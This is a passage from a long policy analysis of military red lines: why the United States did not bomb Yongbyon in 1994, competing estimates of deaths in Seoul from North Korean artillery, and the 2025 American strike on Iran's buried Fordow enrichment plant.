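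"Over the past decade" covers 1990 to 2000, so some of these weapons were in place by June 1994 and others came later. Schwartz did not say how many. If North Korea had deployed them at a steady rate, about 210 would have been in position by the decision, and only about 30 of those would have arrived in the seven months after Clinton's statement on *Meet the Press*. The real pace may have been quite uneven, but those months would account for a large share of the 1994 total only if deployments had surged sharply.

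The hardening that Schwartz described came too late to explain the restraint in 1994. He testified that in the previous 12 months North Korea had moved large numbers of 240 mm rocket launchers and 170 mm guns to hardened sites near the border, which places the programme in 1999 and early 2000, five years after the decision. Those sites would have made a later attack on the guns more difficult. He also said that North Korea had dispersed its forces and improved its camouflage using lessons from American operations in Europe and Southwest Asia, presumably the air campaigns over Kosovo and Iraq. The freeze at Yongbyon was still in force, so North Korea was preparing for American air power in general rather than for a strike on the reactor.

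Schwartz was asking Congress for money, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. But he also said that North Korea had done more to stop a decline in readiness in the past year than in the previous five combined, which implies that its forces had been deteriorating in the mid-1990s. An anonymous reviewer of Cushman's paper had already argued that the North Korean army was poorly trained and could not supply much more than a short thrust into the South. Such a thrust could still have devastated Seoul, so North Korea could deter an attack even with an army that would lose the war.

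Judging by the dates, the cost of enforcement was already high when the United States drew its line, and there is no good evidence that it rose much between then and the decision not to strike.

### South Korea's objections

Kim Young-sam later claimed that he had stopped the strike. In his memoir, quoted in *Thank Kim Young Sam for preserving the peace* (The Japan Times, 2015), he recalled telling Clinton that an air strike would "immediately prompt North Korea to open fire" on major South Korean cities. According to Park and Kidron's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), he also summoned Laney and pleaded against the plan, and told Washington that allowing a war would be a sin against history and the Korean people.

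Kim Young-sam's account varies between tellings, which gives reason to doubt parts of it. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May 2000* (2000) summarises a newspaper interview from that year in which he said a last-minute telephone call to Clinton had prevented the attack. Fox News' *Clinton and Former South Korean President Argued Over Attacking North* reports that he told a news conference there had been several arguments, some lasting more than 40 minutes, but did not say when they took place. In that version, Clinton was sending one aircraft carrier and seven cruisers and destroyers. In the version reported by Na (2009) in *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994*, the fleet was two carriers and 33 destroyers.

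The American call records offer little support for Kim Young-sam's recollection that he argued with Clinton about a strike. The Clinton Presidential Library release includes calls on 7 December 1993 and on 22 June, 14 July, 16 August and 14 October 1994, and the two presidents don't argue about a strike in any of them. The June call lasted 15 minutes and was friendly. The October call lasted 48 minutes, and Kim was plainly upset about the agreement with North Korea, which South Korean newspapers were attacking as too weak. The records can't rule out an earlier quarrel, since the June call took place after Carter's visit, but they make it unwise to rely on Kim's memory alone.

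South Korea's opposition itself is much better documented. In April, Rhee told Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out" and would be 100 times worse than the Korean War, in which he put the casualties at two million. Kim Young-sam said he had refused to commit South Korean troops to support an American attack. Cushman thought the United States would probably prefer to carry out the raid alone, and that may have been possible. South Korea could not physically stop the bombers, but by withholding its troops it could have made any war that followed unmanageable. In 2000, according to Schwartz, South Korea supplied 95% of the combat forces on the peninsula, and the proportion was probably similar in 1994.

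Park and Kidron regard Seoul's refusal to risk war as the decisive reason North Korea got the bomb. They contrast it with Israel, which was willing to use force against Iraq, Syria and Iran and bear the consequences. I think the comparison understates how different those consequences were. Syria did not retaliate for the 2007 raid on its reactor, whereas South Korea faced a million-man North Korean army 25 miles from its capital. A government that expects much worse retaliation may decline to use force without being any less resolute.

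### Did the hostage threat decide the matter?

The case that the threat of retaliation prevented the strike is fairly strong. The reactor was above ground, its location was known, and the United States had weapons that could hit it. In the earlier formula, the chance of success was high and the direct cost of the raid was low, so the expected retaliation dominated the calculation. Perry made a similar point in 1998, telling the next South Korean president, Kim Dae-jung, that the United States had planned for a military confrontation and would undoubtedly have won, but with many casualties, according to a transcript quoted in an Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews. South Korea's opposition also depended largely on the threat to its cities, so treating it as a rival explanation would count the same danger twice.

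The danger to Seoul did not, however, stop the United States from taking other steps that could have led to war. Perry acknowledged in April that the allies had to be ready to fight if the Security Council imposed sanctions, because North Korea was unpredictable. The administration pursued sanctions anyway and was discussing reinforcements when Carter called. Officials who considered any risk to Seoul unacceptable would have avoided those steps. The administration seems to have been willing to run some risk of war, though perhaps not the larger risk that came with bombing North Korea first.

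A strike also had drawbacks unrelated to Seoul. It would not have destroyed any plutonium North Korea might already have hidden, and Cushman did not propose attacking the underground sites where North Korea might be making weapons. One of his reviewers argued that bombing Yongbyon would only delay North Korea's programme, and that it would hide the next one better. Radioactive material from the reactor could also have spread over neighbouring countries. Cushman called this one of the most significant arguments against an attack, and suggested reducing the danger by striking while the reactor was shut down.

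Under the agreement, the United States would get a freeze on the reactor, control over the used fuel and inspectors on the site. A raid could have secured only the freeze. Even an enforcer that expected no retaliation might have preferred such a deal if it trusted the other side to keep it. Kim Young-sam told Clinton in August that North Korean commitments could not be relied on, and Clinton answered that the United States was relying on inspection, not good faith.

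The threat to Seoul and the deal probably both helped prevent a strike. Fear of a war made a strike less attractive, which gave the administration more reason to accept a settlement that its critics considered too generous. North Korea may have offered the freeze because it feared sanctions or an attack, in which case threatening a strike still had some bargaining value despite the risk of war. The record doesn't show what Clinton would have done if Carter had come home with nothing. Because Clinton never had to choose between a strike and a growing arsenal with no agreement in sight, it is unclear whether the threat to Seoul would have been enough to deter him.

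### How nuclear weapons changed the price

Cushman had warned in May 1994 that the opportunity to attack might be closing, because the United States would have to act before North Korea had four or five nuclear missiles in hardened, hidden sites. The freeze postponed that point. In March 2000, Schwartz still described the Yongbyon programme as frozen, although he worried that North Korea might revive it. The arrangement broke down after it emerged in October 2002 that North Korea had been secretly violating its commitments. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

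North Korea's later nuclear weapons are a much clearer case of erosion than the artillery. North Korea built them after the United States had said it would not allow them, and they made any further attempt to enforce the line more dangerous. Park and Kidron judge that a strike today would almost certainly bring a nuclear response. North Korean missiles can also now threaten Japan and the United States as well as Seoul.

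Israeli diplomats drew a lesson from the 1994 decision after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 5 March, Rafael Harpaz, the ambassador to South Korea, said his government had learned from what happened "around 1994", when the decision was not to act, and that North Korea now had 50 to 60 warheads (Lee, 2026, *'We will do our utmost to avoid Iran becoming North Korea'*). Israel's ambassador to Japan, Gilad Cohen, made the same argument six days later.

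They are right that striking became more dangerous later. By waiting, the United States gave up the chance to hit the target while North Korea had at most one or two bombs. Kim Young-sam came to regret his opposition, according to a leaked 2008 cable that Park and Kidron cite. But the size of today's arsenal does not show that a strike in 1994 would have prevented it. The agreement stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years, and a raid might have stopped it for less time while risking a war. Several later governments also had chances to act, so the arsenal reflects their decisions as well as Clinton's. The Asia Business Daily reported that Harpaz did not answer when a reporter asked whether South Korea should have attacked the North as Israel had attacked Iran.

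## Simulations of an artillery attack on Seoul

Estimates of how many people North Korean artillery could kill in Seoul range from a few hundred to ten million. The highest came from Steve Bannon, then President Trump's chief strategist, who said in August 2017 that there was no military solution in Korea until someone could show him that ten million people would not die in the first half hour. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, has cited estimates of up to 300,000 deaths in a few days, and in 2006 the US Defense Department warned of 250,000 casualties. In *Lost Seoul?*, Anderson and Press (2025) compare these figures with their own model, which estimates about 2,600 deaths in the scenario they think most likely.

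The National Interest's *The Hidden Components of the North Korean Military Challenge* describes artillery fire on Seoul as a possible response to an American attack on North Korea's nuclear sites, so these estimates bear directly on the harm that enforcing a red line could cause. North Korea could fire anything from a few rounds to everything it has, and most of the models simulate an attack near the upper end of that range.

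### Earlier estimates

In *The Prospects for Conventional Conflict on the Korean Peninsula*, Bennett (1995), who worked at the American research institute RAND, considered limited and major wars started by North Korea. According to Anderson and Press, he thought North Korea might fire 200,000 long-range rounds into the South on the first day, and that a three-to-five-minute barrage on the Seoul area could cause up to 7,500 losses. He counted both deaths and incapacitating injuries as losses, so he expected fewer than 7,500 deaths.

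Cavazos (2012), in *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, published his whole calculation. A retired US Army officer, he counted 500 Koksans, which are large 170 mm guns, and 200 launchers for 240 mm rockets. Together they could fire 5,400 rounds in an opening volley. He expected a quarter to be duds, which leaves 4,050. He then assumed that each exploding round kills everyone within 12 metres, and that people are spread evenly at Seoul's average density of about 16,189 per square kilometre:

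π × 12² × 4,050 × 16,189 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 29,661 deaths

That is more than seven deaths per exploding round in the first volley alone. In a separate case, with the guns aimed mainly at military targets, Cavazos estimated about 2,800 deaths at first, 65,000 by the end of the first day and 80,000 within a week. The toll rises because he assumed the allies would destroy only 1% of the guns per hour and that half the population would still be exposed after three hours.

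The figure of 29,661 is probably too high. Cavazos estimated that only about a third of Seoul was in range and that this part was less crowded than the rest, yet he used the average density of the whole city. His formula also overestimated the deaths from North Korea's 2010 shelling of Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island, predicting 13 when four people died.

*North Korean Conventional Artillery*, a later RAND study (Barnett et al., 2020), assessed five kinds of attack, using estimates of how many people would be outdoors, indoors or below ground. It estimated that a one-hour barrage on Seoul would cause 87,600 to 130,000 casualties, including 6,620 to 10,680 deaths. The higher casualty figure assumes that about 320 heavy guns and launchers fire 14,000 rounds, according to International Business Times. RAND has not released the full model or its data, so nobody outside RAND can rerun it.

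### How the 2025 model works

North Korea has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but most cannot reach Seoul. Anderson and Press concentrate on the same two weapons as Cavazos, the Koksan and the 240 mm launcher, and estimate that North Korea has 432 of each. About 70% of the country's major weapons are near the border. They assume that two-thirds of those are opposite Seoul and that 80% of these work. Applying these proportions to 432 gives about 161. They use 162 of each, the same number as RAND, for a total of 324 weapons, compared with Cavazos's 700.

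The simulations cover three scenarios. In the first, North Korea attacks by surprise in peacetime, when a quarter of the allied artillery is on alert and needs 15 minutes to respond. In the second, it attacks during a crisis, when three-quarters of the allied artillery is on alert and needs 10 minutes. In the third, the allies strike North Korea's guns first with cruise missiles, and the surviving guns fire on Seoul.

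Each scenario has two versions. The "nominal" one assumes that North Korea's equipment works and that its crews fight until the allies have destroyed them all. The "realistic" one assumes that a quarter of the rounds are duds, that loading, firing and moving take 50% longer, and that units give up after losing 75% of their weapons.

For each exploding round, Anderson and Press assume that 10% of the people within 10 metres die. They chose that radius after studying eight historical cases, including German air raids on Britain and the siege of Sarajevo, which pointed to a radius of 3 to 5.7 metres. They also assume that North Korea aims at neighbourhoods about twice as crowded as the city average. A circle 10 metres in radius there contains about ten people, so an exploding round kills about one. (The formula as printed omits the 10%, but the published totals only make sense with it.)

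With those numbers one can roughly reconstruct the first volley in the realistic crisis scenario. A launcher fires 12 or 22 rockets (17 on average), and a Koksan fires two shells in five minutes. The 324 weapons therefore fire about 3,100 rounds. About 2,300 of these explode, killing about 2,300 people.

After that, two things reduce the killing. The first is that people start to take shelter. In the model, nobody moves for two minutes and a quarter of the population never seeks shelter. A tenth of the city has found protection after five minutes, a third after ten and two-thirds after twenty. Seoul has 3,224 shelters, so the nearest is usually a few hundred metres away, and concrete stairwells offer some protection on the way.

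Meanwhile the allies fire back. All the Koksans and half the rocket launchers operate from hardened sites near the border, whose positions the allies know. A satellite-guided rocket has a 67% chance of knocking out a shelter, so two have an 89% chance. Hitting some 350 targets twice takes about 59 allied launchers, and in a crisis 108 would be ready. The other North Korean launchers move around the countryside and are harder to hit. Radar locates half of those that fire, and allied rockets destroy two-thirds of those located, so a mobile launcher has about a one-in-three chance of being hit each time it fires. By the second volley, about 35 minutes into the attack, few North Korean weapons remain and most people are under cover.

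### Results and tests

The table gives estimated deaths in Seoul. Anderson and Press calculated the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation. They ran each version 10,000 times, each time drawing 35 inputs at random from the values they considered plausible. Each range covers 90% of the runs.

| Scenario | Nominal | Range | Realistic | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack | 4,555 | 869–7,813 | 2,961 | 551–4,728 |
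| Attack in a crisis | 3,642 | 675–5,564 | 2,573 | 470–3,887 |
| Allies strike first | 1,085 | 171–2,127 | 697 | 107–1,372 |

They also varied 34 inputs one at a time. For 27 of them, the death toll changed by less than 5%. The lethal radius matters most, because deaths rise with its square. In the realistic crisis scenario, a radius of 12 metres instead of 10 gives 3,704 deaths, and 15 metres gives 5,788. Each extra rocket launcher adds about 14 deaths.

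These tests are reassuring about errors in any single number, but less so about several failures with a common cause. The simulation draws each input separately, so it will seldom produce a run in which, for example, jamming disables the radars, slows the allied response and delays the sirens.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the drop from Cavazos's 30,000 deaths to 2,600 comes from different estimates of how many people a shell kills in a city, rather than from improvements in South Korea's defences after 2012. Cavazos's figure is for the opening volley, before counter-fire or shelters make much difference, and the comparable figure in the 2025 model is about 2,300. In Cavazos's estimate, about 1.8 times as many rounds explode, and each kills about seven times as many people. The historical cases support the lower estimate of deaths per round.

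RAND's higher death toll probably comes mainly from the number of rounds fired. Its rounds are less deadly than those in the 2025 model, since its results imply that 10% of people die within 6.5 to 7.5 metres of an explosion. At Anderson and Press's realistic rates of fire, 324 weapons could fire about 7,100 rounds in an hour if nobody shot back, half of RAND's 14,000. In their model, counter-fire prevents most of those 7,100 rounds from being fired.

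Some of the contrast with the most alarming estimates comes from comparing casualties with deaths. RAND expects 12 or 13 casualties for every death. If that ratio also held in the 2025 model, 2,573 deaths would mean between 31,000 and 34,000 casualties. The Defense Department's figure of 250,000 casualties would then be about eight times too high, which is a large error but much smaller than the factor of almost 100 that comes from comparing it with deaths.

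### How the allies can lower the cost

Counter-fire and shelters save most lives after the first volley. If North Korea could keep firing 7,100 rounds an hour, a quarter of them duds, and nobody took shelter, about 5,300 people would die every hour. With three-quarters of the population under cover, the rate would fall to about 1,300. Counter-fire would then bring it close to zero, because few guns would be left after an hour or so. South Korea's guided rockets, which it bought partly to destroy bunkers along the border, reduce retaliation, unlike the better weapons in the earlier example, which only improved a strike's chance of success.

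Rockets may be unable to destroy the best-protected sites. Gordon (2019) found that US field artillery lacked munitions able to penetrate well-built underground positions in North Korea. Anderson and Press rely mostly on South Korean launchers, whose rockets have penetrating warheads, but they also tested a case in which half the buried shelters withstood the rockets for eight hours, and found that about 300 more people would die. The increase is small because only about a third of the shelters are buried, and most of the weapons in the surviving ones would be slow-firing Koksans.

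Neither measure does much to reduce the harm in the first few minutes. According to the RAND study, as quoted in 19FortyFive's *North Korean conventional artillery and rocket weapons just how dangerous* (2020), the allies would struggle to halt a bombardment or protect people before it did very serious harm. Anderson and Press agree about the opening volley, which causes nearly all the deaths in their model.

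To reduce those deaths, the allies would have to hit the guns first. Anderson and Press imagine 24 American bombers and several warships launching 648 cruise missiles, which cuts the death toll in a crisis from 2,573 to 697. Attacking the guns while bombing a nuclear site might be a mistake, because North Korea might decide not to retaliate for a raid on one reactor but would probably conclude from an attack on hundreds of gun positions that a war had begun. If attacking the guns made a bombardment certain, it would save lives in Seoul only if the chance of a bombardment after the smaller raid was already above 27% (697 divided by 2,573). China could also mistake the missiles for an attack on itself.

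### Costs outside the model

The 2025 model counts only deaths in Seoul from high explosives. It leaves out injuries, damage to buildings, the effect on the world economy and the towns nearer the border. It also leaves out chemical shells, which Anderson and Press expect would kill many more people. A side calculation adds about 45 deaths if North Korea also fires 38 short-range missiles. North Korea has other new weapons, including the 300 mm rocket launcher covered in Nautilus Institute's *Assessing the DPRK's KN-09 300 mm Multiple Rocket Launcher System*.

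The most serious omission is nuclear war, which effective counter-fire could make more likely. If the allies destroyed the artillery within an hour, other frontline units might collapse too, and North Korea's leaders might threaten or use nuclear weapons to stop the fighting. Their 2022 doctrine allows first use. Even a 1% chance of a nuclear attack that killed 500,000 people, a hypothetical figure, would add 5,000 to the expected deaths, about twice the artillery toll in the realistic crisis scenario.

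The model is also weak evidence about whether officials in 1994 were too pessimistic, because it uses the forces of 2024, including guided rockets that South Korea did not have in 1994. Bennett's estimate is closer to that date, and it allowed for a bombardment lasting all day.

### Deterrence by an exaggerated threat

The threat of retaliation can deter an attack just as well when its likely damage is overestimated. Bannon's remark suggests that at least one senior adviser in 2017 ruled out force based on a death toll almost 4,000 times the 2025 model's realistic estimate for an attack in a crisis. More sober forecasts were also high. *The devastating tolls of a new Korean war* (Hwang, 2017) reported that analysts expected tens of thousands of South Korean deaths on the first day, even without nuclear weapons. Even a correct forecast might not have changed anyone's mind, because South Korea's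 government could well regard 2,600 deaths in its capital as too many, particularly for a raid that might only delay the North's programme.

In Modern War Institute's *Why North Korea's Artillery Threat Should Not Be Exaggerated*, the defence analyst Ju Hyung Kim argues that North Korea has won concessions by threatening Seoul, even though its guns could not destroy the city. He estimates from the Yeonpyeong shelling that a first volley would affect at most 4.8% of Seoul's area. At the city's average density, about 470,000 people live in an area that size, so his conclusion depends on concrete buildings protecting most of them. His data on the Yeonpyeong shelling are also uncertain. He counts about 400 rounds, of which 80 hit the island, while Anderson and Press count 170 rounds and the same 80 hits, which would make the gunners more than twice as accurate.

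North Korea still uses its artillery to send messages. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korean artillery deployed along western border not seen as new weapon* (2026), observers in the South spotted artillery in plain view on the border in October 2026, after Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, had threatened to put new tactical weapons there. South Korea's military judged it to be old equipment. Experts thought it might include a 122 mm howitzer, which is smaller than either weapon in the 2025 model. Artillery in the open is easy to destroy, so North Korea probably meant it to be seen.

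## The 2025 strike on Fordow as a test of burial

North Korea's artillery did not shield the reactor at Yongbyon, which American bombs could easily have destroyed. Iran instead protected its enrichment plant at Fordow by putting it under roughly 80 metres of rock. Only the US Air Force could reach the plant through that rock, and it attacked in June 2025.

### When Iran dug and when others warned it

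Brannan judged from satellite images, in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran*, that the older tunnels at Fordow had been one of the Iranian military's many tunnel facilities, and that Iran's atomic energy organisation took them over some time after March 2005. Iran gave the IAEA a similar account, saying that its Passive Defence Organization had prepared several protected centres and handed this one over in 2007. Other governments told the inspectors that design work had begun in 2006. According to a diplomat quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials said they had to change the number of centrifuges in each cascade, or linked group, to fit the space. That explanation was also consistent with Iran's claim that it had not dug the site for enrichment.

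President Obama and the leaders of France and Britain publicly revealed the Fordow plant on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran had mentioned it in a letter to the IAEA. In the White House transcript, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Gordon Brown spoke of drawing "a line in the sand", but he and Nicolas Sarkozy threatened only sanctions, and none of the three leaders mentioned force. A month later, inspectors found the plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. Iran began enriching there around the start of 2012.

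Israel had been hinting at an attack for some time. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study based partly on interviews with American and Israeli officials, reports that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush in May 2008 to approve an attack on Iran's nuclear sites, and that Bush refused. In June more than a hundred Israeli aircraft practised a flight of 862 nautical miles, two more than the distance to the enrichment plant at Natanz.

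The explicit warnings came later. In November 2011 Ehud Barak began saying that time was running out for a strike. In March 2012 Obama said he was not bluffing when he called an Iranian nuclear weapon unacceptable. Netanyahu drew his red line at the United Nations that September, but in the same speech put the critical moment off until the following spring or summer. He had also asked Obama to announce a red line with consequences, but the administration refused because it wanted to keep the president's options open.

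These dates put nearly all of the burial before the explicit red lines. Iran had dug the halls and laid much of the pipework two years before the first of those lines, Barak's warning. The only protection known to have come much later was the concrete over the ventilation shafts.

However, the rock protected very little until Iran put centrifuges under it between late 2009 and early 2012, and the plant grew more valuable afterwards. By June 2025 it held perhaps 3,000 centrifuges, including most of Iran's IR-6s, its best model, according to JINSA's *Does Israel Need to Strike Fordow?*, an article from an American institute that supported Israel's campaign. So moving more of the programme into the mountain, rather than the digging itself, eroded the threats of 2011 and 2012.

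Inter Press Service pointed out that Iran's letter gives no date for its decision to prepare the protected centres, so it is hard to say which earlier threats, if any, led Iran to dig.

### Barak's zone of immunity

Barak introduced the phrase in a CNN interview. According to The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*, he said it would probably be three-quarters of a year before "no one can do anything practically about it", because Iran was adding redundancy, spreading its programme over many more sites and hiding more of it. As he first described it, the zone was as much about dispersal and concealment as about depth, and it applied to every possible attacker. Makovsky (2011), in *Israel's Closing Window to Strike Iran*, thought Barak was hinting that Israel and the rest of the world might have as little as six months.

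Within a year the idea had narrowed. In August 2012 an anonymous Israeli "decision-maker", whom Rosenthal (2012), in *Barak and Barack*, identifies as Barak, said the Americans were not yet approaching the zone because they had larger bombs and bombers and could repeat the operation several times. On this version, each enforcer's deadline depends on its weapons. Israel's came first because its bombs could not reach Fordow's halls, so an Israeli raid could do only limited damage once the essential work was there.

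American officials replied that Israel would lose little by waiting. Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", whereas the United States could destroy Fordow. American military planners also rejected an Iranian official's claim that the site was impregnable, according to an article by the journalist Joby Warrick quoted in Emptywheel's *Iran Moves Toward Opening Parchin to IAEA* (2012). General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that an Israeli attack would delay Iran's programme but probably not destroy it.

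There were other reasons to think the matter less urgent. According to a Brandeis University analysis, several events in late 2011, including explosions at an Iranian missile site, seemed to have slowed Iran's work on deliverable weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* cites a 2009 technical analysis that found Fordow too small, on its own, to be much use for either power-station fuel or weapons, and a poor backup for Natanz. That argument weakened as Iran enriched uranium further. By JINSA's estimate, enriching uranium to 60% takes 95–99% of the work needed to reach the 90% used in warheads, so even a small plant can do the rest quickly.

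Barak doubted America's willingness to strike more than its ability to do so. He told Obama that there were "no future contracts in statesmanship", because any president would decide according to American interests at the time. This is the commitment problem between allies. Stopping Iran was a vital interest for Israel and, in Barak's view, only an important one for the United States. If Israel let its own option to strike lapse, it would depend on a promise that nobody could enforce, and would also lose influence in Washington. Panetta himself conceded that this was a lot of trust to place in an ally. Waiting was therefore riskier for Israel than for the United States.

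Israel was using the prospect of an attack to push the United States into harsher sanctions, so Barak's deadline was not a neutral engineering estimate. *Restraining an Ally* quotes William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, as saying that the sanctions might otherwise have taken another year or so. Tamir Pardo, who ran Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, later admitted that he had doubted all along whether the attack would happen. But Barak was right about the limits of Israeli bombs. Israel still could not destroy Fordow in June 2025, even though it controlled much of the sky over Iran.

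A closing window is a reason to strike soon, as Moltke argued in 1875, so burial doesn't explain why Israel held back before the deadline. The United States was pressing Israel hard not to attack, Israel's own security chiefs opposed a strike, and by September 2012 Barak had privately told a confidant of Obama that he no longer favoured one. Burial better explains Israel's restraint in the years that followed, when an Israeli air raid could no longer destroy Fordow.

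### How rock stops a bomb

A bomb built to penetrate the ground has a heavy steel case and a fuze that delays the explosion. Only the energy of its fall drives it down, so the depth it reaches depends on its weight, shape and speed and on the strength of the ground. Hard, unbroken rock stops it much sooner than soil does. If the bomb explodes before it reaches a tunnel, only the shock gets there, and the shock weakens with distance.

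According to a June 2025 analysis from King's College London, written before the American raid, Israel's GBU-28 and GBU-72 bombs can penetrate five or six metres of reinforced concrete, and the GBU-57 can penetrate up to 60 metres of rock or concrete. The analysis puts Fordow under about 80 metres. These figures are rough because they treat rock and concrete as equivalent, and other estimates of the depth are greater, including Katz's of close to 100 metres in *Barak: Iran's nuclear program nearing 'immunity zone'*. Still, they suggest that Israel's bombs would fall far short of the facility and a single GBU-57 somewhat short, though several on the same spot might reach it.

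Israel could not simply buy the larger bomb, because it had no aircraft like the B-2 to carry it.

Because Fordow was built under a mountain, only the United States could bomb its halls with conventional weapons, but there were other ways to attack the plant. CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, published shortly before the American raid, favoured Israeli sabotage. It listed a cyberattack, a commando raid and cutting off the electricity, since a power loss had probably just wrecked centrifuges at Natanz. JINSA noted that Israeli commandos had destroyed an underground missile factory in Syria the year before. At Fordow, though, they would have had to fight past Iranian ground forces.

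### The enforcer's side of the race

The two American specialists who began studying Fordow in 2009 worked on this one site for more than 15 years, General Caine said in a briefing transcribed in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025). They studied the geology, tracked the excavated material and the equipment going in and out, and worked with industry on the GBU-57. Caine said that so many scientists were running simulations early in the bomb's development that the project used more supercomputer time than any other in the country.

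By 2025 all this had produced a stockpile of about 20 bombs, according to CSIS. The attack used 14: 12 on Fordow and, as PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes* reports, two on Natanz. That would have left about six, half the number used on Fordow. The stockpile's exact size is secret, and the United States can build more bombs. But if the estimate is about right, Barak's supposed assurance in 2012 that the Americans could repeat the operation several times did not hold in 2025, at least for a target this deep. Striking two plants like Fordow would have required 24 bombs, more than the whole stockpile. Dispersal and hardening are therefore more effective together than either is alone.

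The bombers also had to reach Fordow. King's College London warned that B-2s might have to stay over the target while they dropped several bombs on one point, and that cruise missiles or electronic jamming would first have to suppress Iran's radars. Israel did much of this work in the nine days before the American raid. It won control of the air and struck missile bases and launchers that Iran could have used to retaliate. Iran's allies were also weaker, because Israel had badly damaged Hamas and Hezbollah and the fall of the Assad government had disrupted the arms routes through Syria.

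The rock at Fordow was as thick in 2025 as in 2012, but an attack had become less risky and more likely to succeed. The United States had better bombs, and Iran's weaker air defences and allies reduced the expected losses and retaliation. The simple example, in which a strike gets harder and riskier every year, leaves out this possibility. An enforcer that waits may be lucky, although the United States could hardly have counted in 2012 on the Syrian government falling.

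### What the bombs did

The American bombers aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. The plant needed the shafts for air, but they also gave the bombs a way past much of the rock. Caine said that the first bomb at each shaft broke the new concrete cap, the next four went down the shaft and exploded in the complex, and the sixth was a spare in case another failed. Iran's last-minute concrete may have used up two bombs, about a tenth of the American stockpile, without saving the plant.

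Caine said all 12 bombs hit their aim points and exploded, and that blast and pressure tore through the open tunnels. He based this on computer modelling, intelligence and what the pilots saw, none of which came from inside the halls. He left the formal damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

Satellite images were less conclusive, since they can't show what happened to centrifuges far below the surface. Experts quoted in ThePrint's *Post-US strike satellite images show 'severe damage' to Fordow, but experts disagree* saw six holes in the mountain and thought the plant was severely damaged and perhaps destroyed, but could not confirm it. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* concluded that two bombs had gone into each hole, which is hard to match exactly with Caine's description.

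Two other assessments could both be right, though they seemed to contradict each other. A leaked preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months, according to CBS News. A US official quoted by Ynet said that the attack had taken Fordow "off the table" without obliterating it, and that even 12 bombs could not completely destroy the plant. The official was describing one plant, while the intelligence report estimated the delay to the whole programme, which also depends on how much uranium and how many spare centrifuges Iran still has. If the delay was six months, the cost per year of delay would be twice the cost of the operation.

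Later events suggest that the damage to Fordow was serious. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. According to an analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post, the renewed US and Israeli attacks in 2026 did little new damage to the enrichment plants and instead hit sites linked to building a weapon. Perhaps the two countries saw little left at Fordow worth bombing, but a shortage of GBU-57s could also explain their choice of targets. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the damage, since the IAEA has not been allowed into the bombed sites.

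### The missing uranium

Iran's most valuable nuclear material was its uranium enriched to 60%. Shortly before the war, the IAEA put the stock at 408.6 kilograms, enough for about ten warheads if enriched further. The agency later put it at 440.9 kilograms, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The difference is close to the 33.5 kilograms a month that the agency had reported Iran was producing, so the higher number probably describes the stock when the bombing began.

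JINSA argued during the war that Israel had already made Fordow irrelevant for the time being by hitting the plants at Isfahan that supplied the centrifuges with uranium gas and turned the enriched product into metal. Raas and Long made the same point about bottlenecks in 2006. The argument is sound for a programme that starts with ore, but less convincing for one that already has 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, because Iran could enrich this material to weapons grade without making more uranium gas. It would still have to turn the product into metal, but it might do that at a small, secret site.

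Accounts differ on whether Iran moved any of its uranium stock. Pape, in *The Smart Bomb Trap*, writes that satellite images showed trucks removing material from Fordow two days before the American raid. The images cannot establish what the trucks carried. President Trump said nothing had left the plant, because moving material would have been too slow and dangerous. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reports that in November 2025 the IAEA still believed the uranium had not left the sites at Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, although Iran could have moved it around within them.

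Much of it is probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that his agency believed a significant amount was there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) adds that some may be entombed at Fordow or in other tunnels near Natanz.

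The IAEA has not been able to verify any of this. It stopped all verification work in Iran after the second war began on 28 February 2026. Some inspections have since resumed, but the only ones in the quarter before its November board meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. It also doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started.

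Pape regards this loss of knowledge as the main failure of the strike. Before the strike, inspectors had weighed and sealed the uranium, and afterwards governments had to guess where it was. His criticism is fair, but the monitoring was already incomplete. Grossi had warned for years that his agency no longer knew where all of Iran's centrifuges were. The uranium might also be unusable for now if it lies behind collapsed tunnels, because Iran would need to dig it out, and satellites might detect the work.

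### Did burial fail?

Burial arguably failed, because the United States hit the plant when it chose to. Fordow appears to have stopped enriching, and Iran's retaliation at Al Udeid did little harm. The plant's shafts also gave the bombs a way in, which more rock would not have fixed. Iran probably lost most of its best centrifuges in one night, after spending years building a site to protect them.

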